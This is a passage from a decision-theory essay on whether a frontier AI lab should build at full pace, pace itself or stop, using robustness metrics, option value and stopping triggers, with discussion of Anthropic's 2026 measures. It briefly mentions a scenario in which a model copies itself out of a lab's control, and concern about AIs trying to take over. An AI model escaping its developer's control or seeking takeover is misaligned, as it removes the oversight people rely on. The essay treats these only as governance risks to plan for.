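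Satisficing can also tie a bad option with a better one. At a threshold of 50, the option of closing quietly passes in two states, the same number as stopping and campaigning, which dominates it. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robustness as a requirement, then discarding any dominated options that remain. More seriously, they defend approval voting mainly against voting for a single favourite. They concede that another voting system, one that needs no threshold, may be better still.

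We have little direct evidence that robust satisficing leads to better long-term decisions, because researchers have not used these tools long enough to see the results. Thorstad, writing separately, defends RDM as a practical procedure for institutions, not as a definition of the right choice. Institutions can carry out long analyses, have to deliberate as groups, and need to explain their decisions. Thorstad's example is the planning of London's flood defences to 2100, where climate models could not reliably predict local water levels. A frontier lab also needs to explain its decisions, but it would have to finish the analysis in time to affect its next model.

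### Measures that rank the same options differently

Robustness also has many competing definitions. *Robustness Metrics*, a 2018 paper by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, examines why different measures can rank the same plans differently. It breaks each measure into three choices. The analyst decides whether to use an option's actual score, its regret or a simple pass or fail, then which futures to include, and finally how to combine the results, for example by averaging them or measuring how much they vary.

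The lab's table shows how much these choices matter:

| What the analyst uses | Futures included | How the analyst compares options | Most robust option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Worst only | Highest score | Stop and campaign |
| Regret | Worst only | Lowest regret | Paced frontier |
| Score | All | Highest average, with equal weights | Paced frontier |
| Score | All | Smallest variation | Stop and campaign |
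| Score | Best only | Highest score | Full pace |
| Pass or fail at 50% | All | Most passes | Paced frontier and behind the frontier, tied |

Analysts sometimes judge an option's robustness by its best outcome, which may seem odd but represents the lowest aversion to risk. Choosing the option that varies least can favor a bad one, because an option with a 5 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in every state would not vary at all.

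McPhail and colleagues tested their explanation on a water supply in Australia, a regulated lake in Italy and flood protection on an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine. The cases supported their account of when measures agree and disagree. Earlier studies they reviewed had mixed results. In one, the choice of measure could significantly affect which plan looked best, although the two regret measures tended to agree. In another, a robustness rule, expected value and a precautionary approach all gave similar results.

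The choice of futures is another source of disagreement, which *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) examines separately. A supporter and a critic of a lab could use the same measure and threshold but reach different answers because one included more futures in which rivals follow a careful leader.

Pacing wins or ties under three of the six measures in the table. That agreement gives pacing some support, but it cannot show that the invented scores are right, because the measures all use the same ones.

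### Robustness work on AI

Most work that applies these ideas to AI is written for governments or the industry as a whole. In the 2026 conference paper *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha describes a "robustness gap" in the labs' policies. The policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain much less about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a lab's control but fails to improve itself, and nobody is sure how serious the situation is.

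Mengesha recommends RDM as an alternative to planning around disputed forecasts, but does not carry out an RDM analysis. The paper's main proposal is a public register in which labs, cloud providers and government agencies would record in advance how they would respond to a set of scenarios. It also cites experiments in which groups had to pay jointly to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when people did not know where the danger point was, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. This suggests that a lab's rivals may not slow down even if they too think a catastrophe is possible.

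Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Their proposals include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and more government testing of models. They argue that this preparation would be useful in many futures, including ones where governments take over AI development and ones where they stay out of it. If progress stalled, most of the preparation would be unnecessary, but governments would have lost little besides money.

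This is robust reasoning in a broad sense, but Winter and Bullock do not test their proposals across simulated futures. They justify the cost by expected value, arguing that even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would repay the spending many times over. Their case also depends on the measures having almost no effect on innovation. The lab has no comparably cheap option.

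Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly advise the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. They present this as an alternative both to winning the race and to restricting its speed, so their advice doesn't settle how fast any one lab should go. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also starts from deep uncertainty and recommends that regulators have the resources to act early and rules they can change quickly.

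No one appears to have published an RDM or info-gap analysis of a frontier lab's strategy. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* (2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a project to build exploratory models for AI policy groups. Its author had not seen anyone use computers to explore large numbers of futures for AI governance. The post compares conventional planning to preparing for a board game by predicting the opponent's most likely moves, then having to improvise as soon as the opponent does something else.

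A first analysis of the build-to-steer strategy could start from Gan's model of racing labs and Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can slow down. Both produce results from explicit assumptions, so researchers could run them thousands of times with different hazards, numbers of rivals and speeds of safety research. They would have to add the lab's influence on other companies. They could vary that influence from none to a great deal, as RAND did with the payments by Congress, and find how strong it has to be before staying at the frontier becomes the safer choice.

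## Setting conditions for slowing or stopping

Defenders of the build-to-steer strategy often answer doubts by pointing out that a lab can build now, learn from what it builds, and stop if the evidence turns bad. The decision table leaves this option out because each row is a course that the lab picks once and follows whatever happens. A plan to stop later strengthens the case for building only if the warning comes in time and the lab acts on it.

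### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why it can be better to delay a decision that nobody can undo. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide in ten years, when it will know how much the valley's wildlife is worth. The dam is worth 20 if built now and 16 if built later. The untouched valley is worth either 0 or 30, with equal chances.

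Damming the valley now is worth 20 and never damming it is worth 15 on average, so a government that had to decide today would build. If it waits to learn what the valley is worth, it can build only if the value turns out to be 0, for an average of 23. Without that information, waiting would be worth only 16. The difference of 7 is what Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*, the benefit of learning something before making an irreversible choice. Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

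Both sides of the dispute about frontier labs can appeal to option value. A catastrophe is irreversible, which favours going slowly. But a lab that closes loses its staff, customers and computing power, so it could not easily return if it learned that rivals would have followed its lead. A lab that carries on can still close next year, but its rivals may not slow down again when it does, and nobody can recall a stolen copy of its model. The argument is strongest for pacing, because the lab keeps its place and researchers have longer to learn before models become dangerous. This assumes they will learn something decisive in that time.

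### How triggers work

In an adaptive plan, people decide in advance what to watch, what result will make them act, and what they will then do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for frontier developers, has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers hear about the result and pause related work.
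4. The developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

In the first of its four versions, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

A trigger has to allow for the time it takes to respond. If evaluators need two months to confirm a result and the lab needs another two to halt its work and brief governments, a sign that appears three months before the danger point comes too late. The lab can set the trigger earlier, but it will stop more often for dangers that turn out not to exist. Timing also matters because of competition, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety prefers to keep racing.

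### What a stopping plan adds to the table

Let *d* be the chance that, in the hard state, a clear warning comes in time, and let *c* be the chance that the lab then stops. Full pace has a 5 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in that state and stopping has a 20 percent chance, so a full-pace lab with a plan to stop scores

5 + 15 × *d* × *c*

If *d* and *c* are both 0.5, the lab stops in time only once in four cases, and the entry is 8.75. A paced lab can adopt the same plan, which raises its entry from 10 to 10 + 10 × *d* × *c*. These figures are illustrative, like the table's:

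| *d* and *c* | Full pace, hard state | Paced frontier, hard state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8.75 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

Under maximin, stopping at once remains the best choice unless both the warning and the response are certain. Under minimax regret, the largest regret for full pace stays at 25 however reliable the plan is. That regret comes from the racing state, where the harm is that the lab has made its rivals faster, and a warning about the lab's own models does not address that harm.

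The lab could instead watch for signs that rivals were speeding up in response to it, and leave if it found them. With the same chances of 0.5, full pace's entry in the racing state would rise from 40 to 46.25 and its largest regret would fall to 18.75, still well above the paced frontier's largest regret of 10. Anthropic's stated conditions for stopping concern the danger of AI, not whether Anthropic is causing other companies to speed up.

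The formula assumes that a late stop achieves as much as an early one. This overstates what a late stop achieves if rivals have caught up by then, but may understate it if the lab has striking new evidence to show governments.

It also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the four states are equally likely and the lab stops by mistake with chance *f* in each state other than the hard one. By stopping, a full-pace lab loses 8 points in the easy state and 40 in the steerable one, and gains 25 in the racing state, for a net loss of 23. The trigger is therefore worth having only if 15 × *d* is greater than 23 × *f*. If the alarm works half the time in the hard state, the lab can tolerate false alarms in up to about a third of the other cases. This fairly loose limit depends on the racing state. If rivals would certainly follow a careful lab unless the problem is unsolvable, the lab loses 40 points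 with each false alarm, and the limit falls to about 19 percent when the hard and steerable states are equally likely.

### The conditions Anthropic has stated

In 2023, Anthropic advised assuming a pessimistic scenario until there is enough evidence against it, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. It wrote that in a "near-pessimistic" scenario, its role could involve directing collective effort into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. But Anthropic did not say what would count as enough evidence, so the advice sets no clear condition for stopping, and the company has since trained much stronger models.

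The same document gives a reason to expect *d* to be low. If the worst scenarios look like good ones until very powerful systems exist, and the signs may be "sudden and hard to spot", then good test results are weak evidence. Suppose the hard state has a prior probability of 25 percent, and tests look reassuring 80 percent of the time in that state and 95 percent of the time in the others. A reassuring result lowers the probability of the hard state only to about 22 percent.

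In November 2026, Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise is clear, but its condition is very demanding. It would not be met even if Anthropic's leaders thought safe AI was possible with ten years of international cooperation but unlikely in the present race. It also depends on their beliefs, which outsiders cannot observe.

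The replacement claim makes a lab even less likely to stop. In a reply to StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that stopping is a bad bet if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds AI quickly and a 60 percent chance when somebody else does. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should continue even if the figures fall to 30 and 20 percent. A lab that holds this view needs conditions for leaving based on its influence and its effect on the race, as well as on how dangerous AI is.

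In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, that he would not choose a capability threshold for pausing. Even a very capable AI, he argued, gives no good reason to pause if there is a strong enough case that it is not trying to take over. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop and turn to safety research. When an AI might be able to take over and might want to, he thinks the main question is what a pause would accomplish. Governments and other companies might take the announcement seriously, or they might dismiss it and carry on.

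The table shows how much this matters. Suppose only the hard and steerable states are possible, and *s* is the chance that a campaign for a halt succeeds. A full-pace lab that stops gains 75 × *s* points in the hard state and loses 40 in the steerable one. If *s* is 20 percent, the lab should stop only if it is more than about 73 percent sure that it is in the hard state. If *s* is 50 percent, about 52 percent is enough. Karnofsky is therefore right that a fixed capability threshold would leave out something important. But a lab can nearly always find grounds for thinking that a pause would achieve little, and nobody outside the lab can predict when it will think otherwise.

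Dickens puts three questions to people who defend a later shutdown: under what conditions should a company close, how would anyone know those conditions had been met, and why should anyone expect the company to follow through? Outsiders can't answer these questions from either Amodei's condition or Karnofsky's. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February came closer to making that possible.

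Labs sometimes stop work after a visible failure. Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is evidence that *c* is not close to zero. But OpenAI was reacting to a security breach that had already happened, and a lab that waits for an incident before pausing is relying on the first serious one being survivable.

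### Pressure on a listed company

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, raising $81 billion. Its prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Shareholders, including many employees, could still lose a great deal of money if the company stopped.

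Anthropic's legal form gives it some protection. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for this reason. Dickens believes that the form would allow Anthropic to close voluntarily, but it does not require the company to stop, and such arrangements have a poor record. In June, Fortune (2026) covered a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on companies that give guardians of a mission the power to overrule investors. Only three companies, including Anthropic, have ever done so. Of the other two arrangements, one failed badly and the other has already broken down once.

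Anthropic's founders largely control the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that they can run it indefinitely through a special share and, together with employees, can overrule the trust that oversees it. It would therefore be hard for ordinary shareholders to force the founders to continue or for the trust to force them to stop, so in practice *c* depends mostly on a few people's judgement.

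Those people face strong financial pressure. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. It could easily survive a short pause, but a long one would leave it paying for computers without the income it had expected from new models. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, which a slowdown would have to restrict.

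Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The market's first reaction to a delay was also encouraging. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced that it had postponed training its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But a single day's price can move for many reasons, and investors who accept a six-week delay might react very differently to an indefinite one.

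### The measures of 2026

Anthropic backed the employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* in July. The company said its research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, pointed to the need for tools to control the pace, according to a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its own repositories, up from less than 10 percent before early 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of the company's research.

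This speed-up was the first of Amodei's two reasons for proposing a slowdown in September. He argued that, if left unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He also worried that agents capable of very large-scale damage might exist within 6 to 12 months. He reported that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and urged every frontier lab to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

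At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff moved from capabilities work to safety projects.

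Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. The wait is meant to prevent a chain in which each model quickly builds the next while people lose track of what is happening.

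Of these measures, the training delay comes closest to a trigger. Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models because it decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for them. But it has not published the standard that the model's safeguards must meet in January, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether the company met it or relaxed it. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might simply be a normal gap between training runs. A third replied that someone inside would probably expose such a public deception. Embedded evaluators could answer the question more reliably.

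### How much time the measures gain

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects with a computer model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays for the waiting periods:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
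|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies again to each new model. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. The estimates for the longer wait assume, generously, that a law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

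Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could be substantial for Anthropic's release plans and still have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. But if Anthropic really loses only a few days of ground, the delay is a smaller sacrifice than it appears and a weaker signal to rivals. Its main benefit would then come from the security and alignment work done in those six weeks. On these estimates, the delay alone would barely move a lab from the table's full-pace row towards the paced frontier, while a 60- to 90-day wait for the whole industry would move it considerably further.

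### The case for pausing first

Lifland supports most of Amodei's legislative proposals but would reverse the order of the plan. Lifland thinks it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would have development resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

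This plan is also adaptive and has a trigger, but the trigger is for restarting development. It preserves option value because a pause, unlike a catastrophe, can be reversed. The argument is much stronger for a country than for one lab, because a lab that pauses alone may not regain its place, and its rivals keep building while it waits.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because of AI's benefits, the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He and Lifland disagree partly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years, far more than America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Lifland is right, a domestic slowdown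 cannot last long enough, and an agreement with China is necessary, however difficult. If Amodei is right, a modest delay could be enough if used carefully. Neither has evidence that settles how long alignment will take, and a pause would do harm if it began and the talks with China then failed.

### Plans that a lab later abandons

A lab can sincerely plan to stop if it sees a certain warning, then see that warning and decide not to stop, even if its goals stay the same. Minimax regret can cause this reversal when the lab no longer counts options it has given up. Decision rules that use sets of probabilities can also cause it, for a different reason.

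Suppose a lab builds for a year and then decides what to do if a warning appears. The numbers are illustrative, and the outcomes are certain in each case to keep the example simple:

| Case | Probability | If the lab stops when warned | If it continues when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warning | One third | A careless rival takes over and causes a catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| True warning | Between zero and two thirds | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
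| No warning and no danger | The remainder | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |

This has the same structure as Ellsberg's urn with 90 balls. At the start, the plan to stop has exactly a 67 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the plan to continue has a chance between 33 and 100 percent. A lab that ranks plans by their lowest expected value therefore plans to stop.

Once the warning comes, the chance that it is true could be anything from zero to 67 percent. Stopping might therefore have no chance of success, while continuing has at least a 33 percent chance, so by the same rule the lab now continues. At the start, the plan to stop would succeed whether the warning was true or never came, so it didn't matter how the unknown two thirds was divided between those two cases. The warning rules out the second case, so the plan's chance of success now depends on how likely the first one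 was.

Someone with a single probability for each case would not change course in this way. If they thought a true warning more likely than a false one, they would plan to stop and then do so. The more permissive rule of maximality allows either plan before the warning and either action after it. The lab can therefore keep to its plan, but it can also abandon it, perhaps month after month.

A lab that can foresee the reversal should take it into account before it starts building. Suppose that stopping today would give a known 50 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the lab can bind itself to stop when warned, building first gives a 67 percent chance, and it should build. If it expects to continue despite the warning, the lowest chance from building first is 33 percent, and under its own rule it should stop today. The defence that a lab can build now and stop later therefore depends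 on how reliably the lab can bind itself to stop.

Karnofsky thinks it unwise for companies to make ironclad promises in a field that changes so quickly, because a promise may later turn out to be a bad one. A lab can reduce this risk by committing to a procedure instead of a permanent stop. It could publish which test results would trigger a short pause, let outside evaluators declare when those results had occurred, and give public reasons before resuming. The evaluators would make it harder for the lab to ignore a warning, and the lab could still resume if the warning proved false.

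A law could bind the lab more firmly. Amodei proposes letting governments block the release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees, but expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Such a law would also bind rivals. In the example, stopping on a false warning is disastrous only because a careless rival takes over. If the rival had to stop too, stopping would avoid catastrophe in every case, and the lab would have no reason to abandon its plan.
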